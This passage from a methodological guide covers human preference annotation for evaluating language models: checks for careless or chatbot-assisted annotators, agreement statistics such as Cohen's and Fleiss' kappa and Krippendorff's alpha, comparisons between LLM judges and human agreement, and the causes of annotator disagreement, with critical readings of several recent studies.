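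| Annotator | Known answer | Identical answers | Reversed repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, who is careful and knows about wool | Right | Neither | Prefers the same answer |
| Always picks the left side | Right half the time | Left | Switches answers every time |
| Picks a side at random | Right half the time | Left or right | Prefers the same answer half the time |
| Always picks "neither" | Wrong | Neither | Neither both times |
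| Lena, who is careful but doesn't know about wool | Wrong on wool, right elsewhere | Neither | Prefers the same answer |

An annotator who always presses "neither", as Lena does, passes two of the checks and fails only the known-answer pair about wool. Pairs of identical answers also need a "neither" button, because any label would be arbitrary if annotators had to choose one answer.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two rules for known-answer pairs, which they call golden questions. The answer must be certain, and the pair must look like the rest of the work. They tested the second rule on 90 annotators, who each judged which of two responses was safer for nine questions, including two checks. Half of the annotators saw ordinary-looking checks, and the other half saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling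 them which response to select.

With the ordinary-looking checks, annotators who passed both got 92.2% of the other seven questions right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed at least one. With the added sentence, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was about four points wider with the ordinary-looking checks, but with 45 people in each half, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

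Liu, Cai and colleagues check annotators using the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. Selecting pairs this way takes little work, but a reward model that has learned to favour long answers could pick B in the jumper comparison with high confidence, and the project would then mark Maya as careless for disagreeing. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts review the selected pairs, which would prevent this if the experts know the subject.

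In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate how similar two answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. To check the ratings, they showed each annotator two pairs of identical answers and repeated three earlier pairs with the answer order reversed, at least 12 items after the originals. Of the 48 ratings of identical pairs, 46 were 5s and two were 4s. On the reversed repeats, 16 of 24 ratings of overall similarity stayed the same, and none moved by more than one point.

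The results suggest that the annotators were paying attention, but provide only weak evidence about position effects. A similarity rating doesn't favour either answer, so it can't show whether a person tends to prefer the one on the left. The same people might have been less consistent if asked to choose the better answer.

### How many checks it takes

A few checks can't establish whether an annotator is careful. If three comparisons are repeated, an annotator who picks sides at random has a one in eight chance of choosing the same answer as before on all three.

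Expert review is particularly weak at detecting careless annotators when the answers are close. If 60% of careful people would choose A, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and someone tossing a coin agrees 50% of the time. If 90% would choose A, the careful annotator's agreement rises to 82%, while the coin-tosser's stays at 50%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How Humans Help LLMs* how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful 80% or 90% of the time. On three of four datasets, the expert would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under favourable assumptions. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert doing a weekly check of that size would have to repeat 10% to 50% of the work.

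They propose repeating pairs instead, which compares each annotator only with their own earlier choices. If careful annotators repeat 95% of their labels and annotators who choose at random repeat 50%, the two groups are easy to tell apart. The method works much less well if careful annotators often change their minds. In the chatbot memory study described earlier, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days.

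The model also assumes that a careless annotator picks between the two answers at random. But someone who always clicks left would repeat every label if the answers stayed on the same sides, and would look like the most reliable annotator on the project. This is the main reason to swap the sides when a comparison is repeated.

### Reading times and fatigue

Very short reading times are the simplest sign of carelessness, but they should be judged against the length of the text. Lyu and colleagues told annotators to expect five to ten minutes for long pairs and less than a minute for short ones. At 240 words a minute, two answers of 300 words each take two and a half minutes to read, so an annotator who labels them after 20 seconds can't have read both. A long time is weak evidence of careful reading, because the annotator may have been doing something else. Lyu and colleagues paid by the hour,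 which removes the reward for rushing but still rewards time spent away from the task.

Fatigue shows up as a change within a session, such as falling reading times or an annotator pressing the same button all afternoon after using all of them in the morning. To test for it, a project can spread pairs with known answers evenly through the session, give each annotator the pairs in a different random order, and compare early with late accuracy. Without the random order, accuracy might fall only because the later pairs are harder.

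The obvious remedies are shorter sessions and less text per judgement. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* showed experts three answers at a time and dropped the idea of adding more models because the extra reading was too much for them.

### Paying for correct answers

Some projects pay a bonus to annotators who pass the checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse this as a contract between a company that can't observe effort and an annotator who knows the payment rule. The annotator chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against the trouble of earning it.

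In their model, adding checks makes such a bonus fairer, but only slowly. More checks make the result more predictable, so annotators can relax until their work is only just good enough to pass, where getting the bonus still depends on luck.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this with an ideal in which the company can see quality directly. With n checks, the company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) if pay includes a bonus for reaching a pass mark, and to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the score. If these rates held exactly, going from 10 checks to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of about 4.5 with the bonus and 10 with steadily rising pay.

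The theory assumes that annotators can produce better labels by trying harder. This fails for Lena, who doesn't know how to wash wool, unless the prospect of a bonus makes her look it up. The theory also assumes that annotators try equally hard on checks and on ordinary pairs. This fails if they recognise the checks, for example because the same few keep coming back, so Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred checks.

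The experiment shows that annotators who fail a check also tend to do poorer work elsewhere. It doesn't show whether bonuses make annotators more careful, because all 90 were offered a bonus worth half the base payment, so there was no group without one to compare.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

A bonus for correct labels also rewards annotators who paste the pair into a chatbot and copy its choice. The project then pays for a chatbot's preferences instead of human ones. This does the most harm when the labels are used to check an LLM judge, because the judge may then be compared with a similar model, or with itself, instead of with people.

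The usual checks are poor at catching annotators who have a chatbot do the judging. A good chatbot will get most clear-cut pairs right, particularly if a reward model chose the pairs, and it will notice when two answers are identical. Repeating a pair with the answers in reverse order may help a little. In *PRIMEAPE*, LLM judges kept their verdict after a swap in only 65% of comparisons. They picked whichever answer came first both times in 15%, and whichever came second in 4%. But people are inconsistent too, so a changed verdict isn't enough to tell whether a person or a chatbot made the judgement.

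Written reasons offer better clues. Long, polished explanations that arrive seconds after the pair appears are suspicious, as are identical phrases in different annotators' explanations. Spoken reasons, which Watts and colleagues collected for their study of Indian languages, are slightly harder to fake. A project can also have annotators label a few dozen pairs on a video call, then compare those labels with their unsupervised work.

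The instructions should specify which tools annotators may use and how. Annotators who judge accuracy need to look things up, and many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results. A workable rule is that annotators may use any tool to find a source for a claim, but must read the source themselves and may not ask a chatbot which answer is better.

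## Measuring agreement between annotators

Annotators who know the subject and pass every check still label some pairs differently. Researchers usually report agreement as a single figure, which depends heavily on how they count "neither" labels. The same set of labels can yield 60%, 75%, 84% or 90% agreement.

### Four percentages from 100 pairs

Suppose Maya and Ravi, working separately, label the same 100 pairs of answers as A, B or neither.

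| | Ravi: A | Ravi: B | Ravi: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya: A | 28 | 5 | 8 | 41 |
| Maya: B | 5 | 24 | 7 | 36 |
| Maya: neither | 8 | 7 | 8 | 23 |
| Total | 41 | 36 | 23 | 100 |

Strict agreement is the share of pairs to which Maya and Ravi give the same label, counting "neither" as a label. Here it is 28 + 24 + 8 = 60 of 100 pairs, or 60%. On another 30 pairs, one of them picks a side and the other chooses "neither". Giving half a point for each of those raises the figure to 75%. A researcher who cares only about decisive labels drops every pair with a "neither" label. That leaves 62 pairs, and Maya and Ravi make the same choice on 52 of them, or 84%. Lenient agreement, the share of all pairs on which they do not pick opposite answers, is 90%.

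The right percentage depends on the use. A developer who discards "neither" labels before training a reward model needs the agreement on decisive labels. Strict agreement is useful for checking whether an LLM judge calls ties on the right pairs. Lenient agreement shows how rarely two annotators prefer opposite answers, but it is easy to inflate. Someone who pressed "neither" on all 100 pairs would have 100% lenient agreement with Maya and 23% strict agreement.

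The sample of 100 pairs is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the strict figure is wide, from about 50% to 69%.

### Allowing for luck

Two people who never read the answers would still agree on some pairs. For two annotators who label the same pairs, the usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. To find pe, analysts assume that each annotator assigns labels at random but at their observed frequencies. Maya and Ravi each choose A 41% of the time, B 36% and neither 23%, so pe = 0.41² + 0.36² + 0.23² = 0.35. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

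The same correction works for the other three percentages.

| Way of counting | Agreement | Expected by luck | Corrected for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 35% | 0.38 |
| Half credit for a neither label against a choice | 75% | 53% | 0.47 |
| Decisive labels only | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Lenient | 90% | 70% | 0.66 |

Luck alone would give 70% lenient agreement, so a lenient figure of 90% is slightly less impressive than 84% on decisive labels.

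The half-credit row is an example of weighted kappa, which suits options that have an order. It adds up disagreements according to their size:

κw = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by luck)

If a disagreement between A and "neither" counts as 0.5 and one between A and B counts as 1, the observed disagreement is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.25. The disagreement expected by chance is 0.47, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.47 = 0.47. Some analysts square the distances, which lowers the weight of a one-step disagreement from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises weighted kappa to 0.54 for the same labels.

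Weighted kappa works well for graded scales, where "A slightly better" is closer to "A much better" than to "B much better". If the scale includes a "neither" option, weighted kappa counts it as halfway between A and B. That is reasonable if the annotator found the answers equal, but not if she couldn't judge them.

### More than two annotators

Many projects rotate answer pairs among a pool of annotators, so no two people label exactly the same set. Fleiss' kappa can handle this as long as every answer pair receives the same number of labels. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates po and pe differently. To get po, analysts take every possible combination of two labels for an answer pair, calculate the share that match, and average these shares across all answer pairs. With three annotators per answer pair, a unanimous verdict scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3,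 because only one of the three combinations matches. To get pe, analysts pool everyone's labels, work out each label's share of the total and add up the squares of those shares.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these statistics:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the pairs. Alpha can be computed when some labels are missing or the number of labels varies from pair to pair, and the analyst chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. If all disagreements count equally, alpha for Maya and Ravi is 0.39. This differs slightly from kappa because alpha includes a correction for small samples.

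Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, calculated Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha from the same votes. Ten annotators (six caregivers and four other specialists) compared replies that language models had written to a simulated dementia patient. Three of the ten judged each of the 400 pairs and could choose either reply or a tie. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, with all disagreements counted equally. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59, with a tie treated as midway between preferring one reply and preferring the other.

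### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low even when two annotators agree on most pairs. Suppose they compare answers from models X and Y and make the same choice on 90% of pairs. If each prefers X on half the pairs, the agreement expected by chance (pe) is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each prefers X on 90% of pairs, pe rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. If each prefers X on 95%, kappa is −0.05. If both prefer X on every pair, they agree completely, but pe is 100% and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

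The low values still carry some information. In the 95% case, each annotator prefers Y on five pairs, but they never both prefer Y on the same pair. Their labels reliably show that X is the better model, but cannot be used to find the questions on which Y does better.

Kappa also depends on whether the researcher records the winner by model or by letter. If the researcher records letters and randomly assigns A and B to the models' answers, each annotator will choose A about half the time, however strong X is. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is about 0.80 in all three examples with 90% agreement. Recording letters compares annotators with someone who guesses blindly, while recording models compares them with someone who knows which model usually wins. Both methods are defensible, but a kappa based on letters isn't comparable with one based on models.

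### The effect of ties in two studies

Zheng and colleagues compared six models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. On the answers to the opening questions, their annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time with ties counted as a label and 81% with ties excluded. On the follow-ups, the figures were 67% and 82%. The researchers give the agreement expected from random choice as 33% with ties and 50% without.

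In the published counts, the 63% comes from 721 comparisons between two people's votes, and the 81% comes from the 479 in which both picked a side. In about 66 of the 721, both people must therefore have chosen a tie; in about 176, only one did; and in about 91, they picked opposite sides. Half credit would give 75% and lenient agreement 87%, a pattern much like Maya and Ravi's. Roughly a fifth of the votes were ties, although annotators had instructions to use the tie button sparingly.

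Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, report an even wider gap between strict and lenient agreement. Two researchers ranked AI-written research proposals on ten topics, judging each of five qualities separately and allowing ties. Ma's team converted the rankings into pairwise comparisons. The two researchers gave the same label in 44% of comparisons. In another 46%, one called a tie while the other had a preference. They preferred opposite proposals in the remaining 10%, so lenient agreement, which Ma and colleagues call non-contradiction, was 90%.

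Much of that 90% lenient agreement could have arisen by chance. If each researcher had called ties at random on a third of comparisons and split the rest evenly between the two proposals, they would have preferred opposite proposals in 22% of comparisons, so lenient agreement would have been 78%. One would have called a tie while the other chose a proposal in 44% of comparisons, close to the 46% in the study.

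### Reported levels

Early projects reported similar levels of agreement. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% human agreement with the collected labels for summaries and 73% agreement between annotators for general instructions.

If two annotators choose between two answers and make independent errors at the same rate, 73% agreement means that each is wrong about 16% of the time, not 27%. Shen and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and the reward models trained on them kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Training can therefore work despite ordinary levels of disagreement, as long as the errors are random.

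The largest recent figure comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Their 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared long reports researched and written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs and had to choose one report. All three chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs.

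In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared an LLM judge with people instead. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs of answers to harmless questions that sound risky. The table shows these results alongside Hwang and colleagues' expert rankings of research reports.

| Study | What annotators compared | Who is compared | Options | Agreement |
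|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Long research reports, 5,651 pairs | Three of 16 experts per pair | A or B | 71.4% raw, Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Computer science reports | Two experts | Rankings with ties | 55.0% strict |
| Song and colleagues | Replies to a simulated dementia patient, 400 pairs | Three of ten caregivers and specialists per pair | Better, tie, worse | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, Krippendorff's alpha 0.59 |
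| Ma and colleagues | Research proposals on ten topics, five qualities | Two researchers | Rankings with ties | 44% strict, 90% lenient |
| Yoon and colleagues | Answers in three languages, about 100 pairs each | An LLM judge and one person per language | A, B or tie | Cohen's kappa 0.63 to 0.66, 88% to 93% on decisive labels |

The pairs differ in difficulty between studies, so the agreement rates in the table can't be used to rank the annotators. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports, kept the two best for each question, and didn't allow ties, so their annotators had to choose between reports of similar quality. Zheng and colleagues compared models ranging from GPT-4 to a small model with no chat training, so many of their pairs were easy. Their 81% agreement on decisive labels is therefore not evidence that graduate students judge more reliably than the experts, whose agreement was 71.4%.

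In the dementia study, annotators from the same pool agreed much less when the comparison was harder. Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 when Song and colleagues compared their own model with a small one that had no training for the task, but 0.43 when they compared it with GPT-5.4, whose performance was much closer.

Agreement on the research reports also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. In a forced choice where chance agreement is 50%, raw agreement is 0.5 + kappa/2, or about 75% for law and 67% for the arts. Lv and colleagues call law more verifiable and the arts inherently subjective, which is consistent with this ranking.

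Quality control may have raised their overall agreement rate. The team audited labels, sent some pairs back to new annotators and discarded those that never reached a majority. The rate covers only the 5,651 pairs in the finished dataset, after these steps. A project that calculated agreement on every first label would probably report a lower rate.

Annotators can agree much more often when the question has an intended answer, which a choice between two good reports does not have. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two annotators decided whether a chatbot should apply a user's stored preference in a given situation. They agreed on 99.25% of the situations from 200 sampled pairs, with a kappa of 0.985. But a language model had written each pair so that the preference applied in only one of the two situations, and the researchers had revised the situations before this check.

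Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". The boundaries are conventions, and the words hide important differences. Maya and Ravi's agreement is "fair" with three labels but "substantial" when only decisive labels are counted.

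### The same person three days later

Two annotators can disagree because they want different things from an answer or because their own judgements are inconsistent. Researchers can measure this inconsistency separately through test-retest agreement, by showing an annotator the same pair again later and checking whether the two judgements match.

The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of chatbot memory, used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They judged 75 pairs again after three days, and their consistency varied with the strength of their first preference. The intervals in the table treat the 75 comparisons as independent.

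| First preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

Strong preferences should be more stable, since a small change of mind can't reverse them. They were more stable by 15 points, but the interval for that difference runs from about −7 to 37 points, so chance could have produced it. The uncertainty is larger than the interval implies, because all 75 comparisons came from only ten people and one erratic person could have moved the rates.

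The "about the same" option makes these rates harder to interpret. A participant who moved from "A slightly better" to "about the same" counts as inconsistent, just like one who switched to B. The option also lowers the rate of agreement expected by chance. About 18% of the study's usable labels were ties, so someone who had picked a side and then answered at random in those proportions would have picked the same side again about 41% of the time, not 50%. That is roughly the lower bound of the interval for slight preferences.

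In response, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 "much better" pairs. Its accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies to clear preferences and would probably be lower on the full set.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for an LLM judge?

Lv and colleagues describe their experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Their system, which writes scoring criteria for each question, picked the experts' majority choice in 65.7% of test pairs. They conclude that it has closed most of the gap to the upper bound and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

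An LLM judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so the human agreement rate is the lowest possible ceiling on the judge's agreement with them. Suppose a share q of suitable annotators, at least half, would choose answer A. Two of them picked at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random annotator with probability q. If q is 0.8, the two annotators agree 68% of the time and the judge agrees with an annotator 80% of the time. The judge's advantage is (2q − 1)(1 − q), which is zero only if the annotators are evenly split or unanimous.

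The highest score a judge could reach may be above 71.4%, depending on how the experts' disagreement is spread across pairs. If the experts were divided to the same degree on every pair, q, the probability that an expert picks the favoured report, would be about 0.83. A judge that always chose the favoured report would then match one expert 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time. If all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs and the experts were unanimous on the rest, the judge could do no better than 71.4% on either measure. The system's score of 65.7% could therefore be 6 to 26 points below its limit. Three votes per pair can't show which case is closer to the truth, because both produce the same proportion of unanimous pairs. More votes on a sample of pairs would help.

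LLM judges have agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, with 85% agreement when ties were excluded. To explain this, Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is 33%, but a judge that chooses A agrees with two of the three people. They therefore set the upper limit differently, as the rate at which one person's vote matches the majority. On the opening questions, this limit was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 was five points below it without ties, at 85%, and 15 points below it with ties, at 66%.

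In the study of research proposals, two LLM judges gave the same label as a person in 63.7% and 65.0% of comparisons, while the two people agreed with each other in 44%. A judge's average agreement with the two people could not have exceeded 72%, because a judge can match only one of them when they differ.

A similar claim about test-retest agreement has the same flaw. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes the reward model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% rate at which participants repeated their strong preferences. If each choice varies independently around a settled preference, someone who repeats 73.9% of choices follows that preference about 85% of the time. A model that always predicted the settled preference would therefore be about 85% accurate.

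However, a judge that exceeds human agreement is not necessarily better than a person, because the comparison is often uneven. Song and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 between their LLM judge and the human majority, compared with 0.52 among the annotators. The judge had the easier target, since a majority vote is more stable than one person's vote. The researchers also used the human tie labels to decide how small a score difference should count as a tie for the judge, though other reasonable cut-offs changed kappa by less than 0.03. Yoon and colleagues had only one annotator per language, so they could not compare their judge with a second native speaker.

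Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator and keep the others' labels as the target.
2. On each item, check whether the LLM or the omitted person agrees with more of the others.
3. Calculate how often the LLM does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the LLM.
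4. Test whether the LLM's rate is significantly higher than the person's, after subtracting an allowance from the person's rate because human labels cost more.
5. Repeat for every annotator. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

If three people vote A, A and B, a judge that picks A does as well as either person who chose A and better than the one who chose B. At least one LLM passed the test on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, which included language and image tasks. The test makes an allowance for cost, so a judge can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

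The test still treats the other annotators' labels as correct, so an LLM that shares their mistakes can score higher than a person who avoids them. Accuracy is better measured against labels from someone who has checked the facts. Agreement among uninformed annotators does not limit how well an LLM can score against those labels.

### What to report with an agreement figure

Readers can compare two agreement figures only if both reports state the following:

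- The options on the screen, the wording of any neither option, and whether the labels are overall verdicts or concern one criterion.
- How the calculation treats neither labels: as a label of their own, as half a match, as compatible with either side, or not at all.
- Who is compared with whom. If a majority is involved, the report should say whether it includes the vote under comparison.
- Raw agreement next to any corrected figure, with the name of the statistic, the share of each label and any weights.
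- Whether the labels refer to randomly assigned letters or to named models.
- The number of pairs, annotators and labels per pair, with a confidence interval that allows for several labels from the same person or question.
- Which models wrote the answers, how the researchers chose the pairs, and which pairs they dropped or relabelled before the calculation.
- For test-retest agreement, the delay and whether a move to "neither" counts as a change.

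Most of the first half of this list is easier to check if researchers also publish the table of label counts. For two annotators and three options, this table has nine numbers, from which a reader can calculate strict, lenient and decisive agreement as well as kappa.

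## Why annotators disagree

An agreement figure shows how often annotators gave different labels, but not why. Suppose one annotator picks answer A and another picks B. The second may have made a mistake, may want something different from an answer, may have understood the task differently or may have no firm preference. The recorded labels are the same in all four cases, but each case needs a different remedy.

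### Four causes

A label is an error if the annotator would withdraw it after reading more carefully or learning a relevant fact. Lena picks B in error because she doesn't know about wool. Someone who does know may make the same error by skimming past the word "hot".

Maya and Tom differ in taste. Tom puts completeness first and already knows about the hot water, so pointing it out would not change his judgement.

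Annotators can also interpret the task differently, or an undefined criterion such as "helpful". For example, one annotator might judge the answers about the stained jumper as advice for a fresh stain, and another as advice for an old one.

Finally, an annotator may have no settled preference. Omar owns no wool and has no view on how long a chatbot's answers should be, but he has to choose. Today he picks B because he likes the tip about the dry cleaner, and next week he picks A because it is short. Neither choice misreports his opinion, because he had none before someone asked.

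### Data that would tell the causes apart

Further tests on the same pair would separate Lena from Tom and Omar.

| Why the annotator chose B | Same pair a week later | After someone points out the hot water | After a clearer question or criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | Often switches to A | Switches to A | May still slip |
| Missing knowledge | B again | Switches to A | B again |
| Taste | B again | B again | B again, unless the instructions overrule the taste |
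| A different reading of the task | B again | B again, if the annotator already knew | Switches to A if the new wording rules out the old reading |
| No settled preference | A or B | May switch, but not firmly | May switch even if the new wording means the same |

Haste and the lack of a preference both make labels unstable. Pairs with one clearly better answer help to separate these causes, because a hasty annotator makes mistakes on those too, while a careful annotator who has no preference between closer answers should get them right. Taste produces a consistent pattern across questions, since an annotator who prefers fuller answers will keep choosing them. Analysts need many labels from each person to see that pattern.

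A project should also run these tests on some pairs that annotators agreed about. Slips are more common in disputed pairs, so labels on those pairs will change more often than labels in the dataset as a whole.

### Ten sources of disagreement in two datasets

Researchers usually have only the original labels and the two answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works from these in two datasets of open-ended requests, drawn mostly from real conversations with chatbots. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, marking one answer as slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. For its 12,000 pairs, the paper treats a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

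"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

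The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories.

| Source of disagreement | What annotators may differ about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reasonable reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail or explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | When to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
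| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to prefer the answer that does what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
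| Errors | Whether an answer's mistakes are visible and how much they matter | 14% | 24% |

The researchers attributed one disagreement between annotators to verbosity. The user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer had 356 words while the other had 53. They attributed another disagreement to an underspecified task. The user had told the model to pretend to be a database server, which could mean describing what such a server does, as one answer did, or imitating its command line, as the other did.

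Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. They take this as evidence that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

### Does the 75% figure hold up?

The evidence for the 24% figure is limited. The researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement. Their kappas for assigning exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58. The 95% interval for a share of 24% is about 17% to 33% with 100 pairs and 14% to 37% with 50.

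Many pairs also have more than one listed cause, since each column of the table adds up to about 160%. The jumper pair would probably count under both verbosity and errors. It would then count as evidence for the claim about preferences even if every vote for B came from people who, like Lena, didn't know about wool.

The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, not mistakes by annotators. An annotator who clicked on an answer without reading it leaves no trace in the text, and a coder who later reads the necklace pair can attribute the disagreement to the large difference in length. The shares of 14% and 24% are therefore not an upper limit on annotator error. Counting how often *undisputed* pairs differ in length and format would show whether these differences are more common in disputed pairs.

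The number of diverging pairs isn't evidence of differences in taste either, because mistakes alone could produce it. If four people want the same thing but each independently makes a mistake on 12% of pairs, at least one of them will dissent on 40% of pairs. The definition of a diverging pair is narrower than a pair with at least one dissent, so the error rate needed to produce the observed number would be somewhat higher than 12%, but the 73% agreement reported for general instructions already implies a rate of about 16%.

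Even if the 75% is right, it combines two causes that need different remedies. A clearer request would settle many of the disputes over the database server, but not which of two comic poems is funnier. The hand-coding shows that most disputed pairs contain something on which sensible people could differ, but we would have to ask the annotators whether that was why they disagreed.

### Responses with no opinion behind them

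Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels are not stable preferences in the first place. They draw on sixty years of survey research, in which people often answered questions on which they had no opinion. They sort annotators' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is a response from someone with no preference to report. It says nothing about that person's values, and analysts should exclude it or give it less weight.
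- A constructed preference is one the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may not survive a change of wording.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or an annotator who didn't read the answer. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects real values or tastes, though it may not be fully formed. Analysts can train on it and keep the differences between people.

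Omar's label is a non-attitude or a constructed preference, depending on whether he weighed anything at all. Tom's is genuine.

To illustrate the types, the researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, for cases where one person had given different scores to the same reply to the same message. They found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unformed preference. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classed this as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Another annotator, who gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, had probably not read it the first time.

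These shares cover only responses already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. Largely for that reason, they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Some of those annotators may have moved the slider carelessly.

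### How the researchers measured inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not compare repeat ratings and needed another measure of inconsistency.

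They had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected from as many of that annotator's ratings picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. The researchers treat this as a sign of a stable preference, and a ratio near or above 1 as a sign of a weak or missing preference.

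But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each starting prompt at 11 levels of harm, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary within a theme. Suppose Maya rates five privacy prompts, ranging from innocent to dangerous, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and would give the same ratings tomorrow. Omar gives all five a 70 because the word "privacy" sounds serious. Omar's ratio is zero, the best possible, while Maya's could easily be around 1. Erratic annotators will also have high ratios, so the measure doesn't distinguish them from discerning ones.

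It may also favour strict annotators. The half of the group with lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The link could be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything on a serious theme close to 100 has little room to vary.

The 18.6% also needs correcting, because the effect of removing inconsistent annotators is 11.3%. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to combine both comparisons.

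Some of those 17 reversals would probably have happened even if the simulation had removed a random half of the annotators instead. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of them to fall in the middle three of the 11 levels. If a prompt's average rating is near 50, removing any half of the annotators can move it to the other side of 50. The simulation didn't test a random half, so it doesn't show how many reversals to expect by chance.

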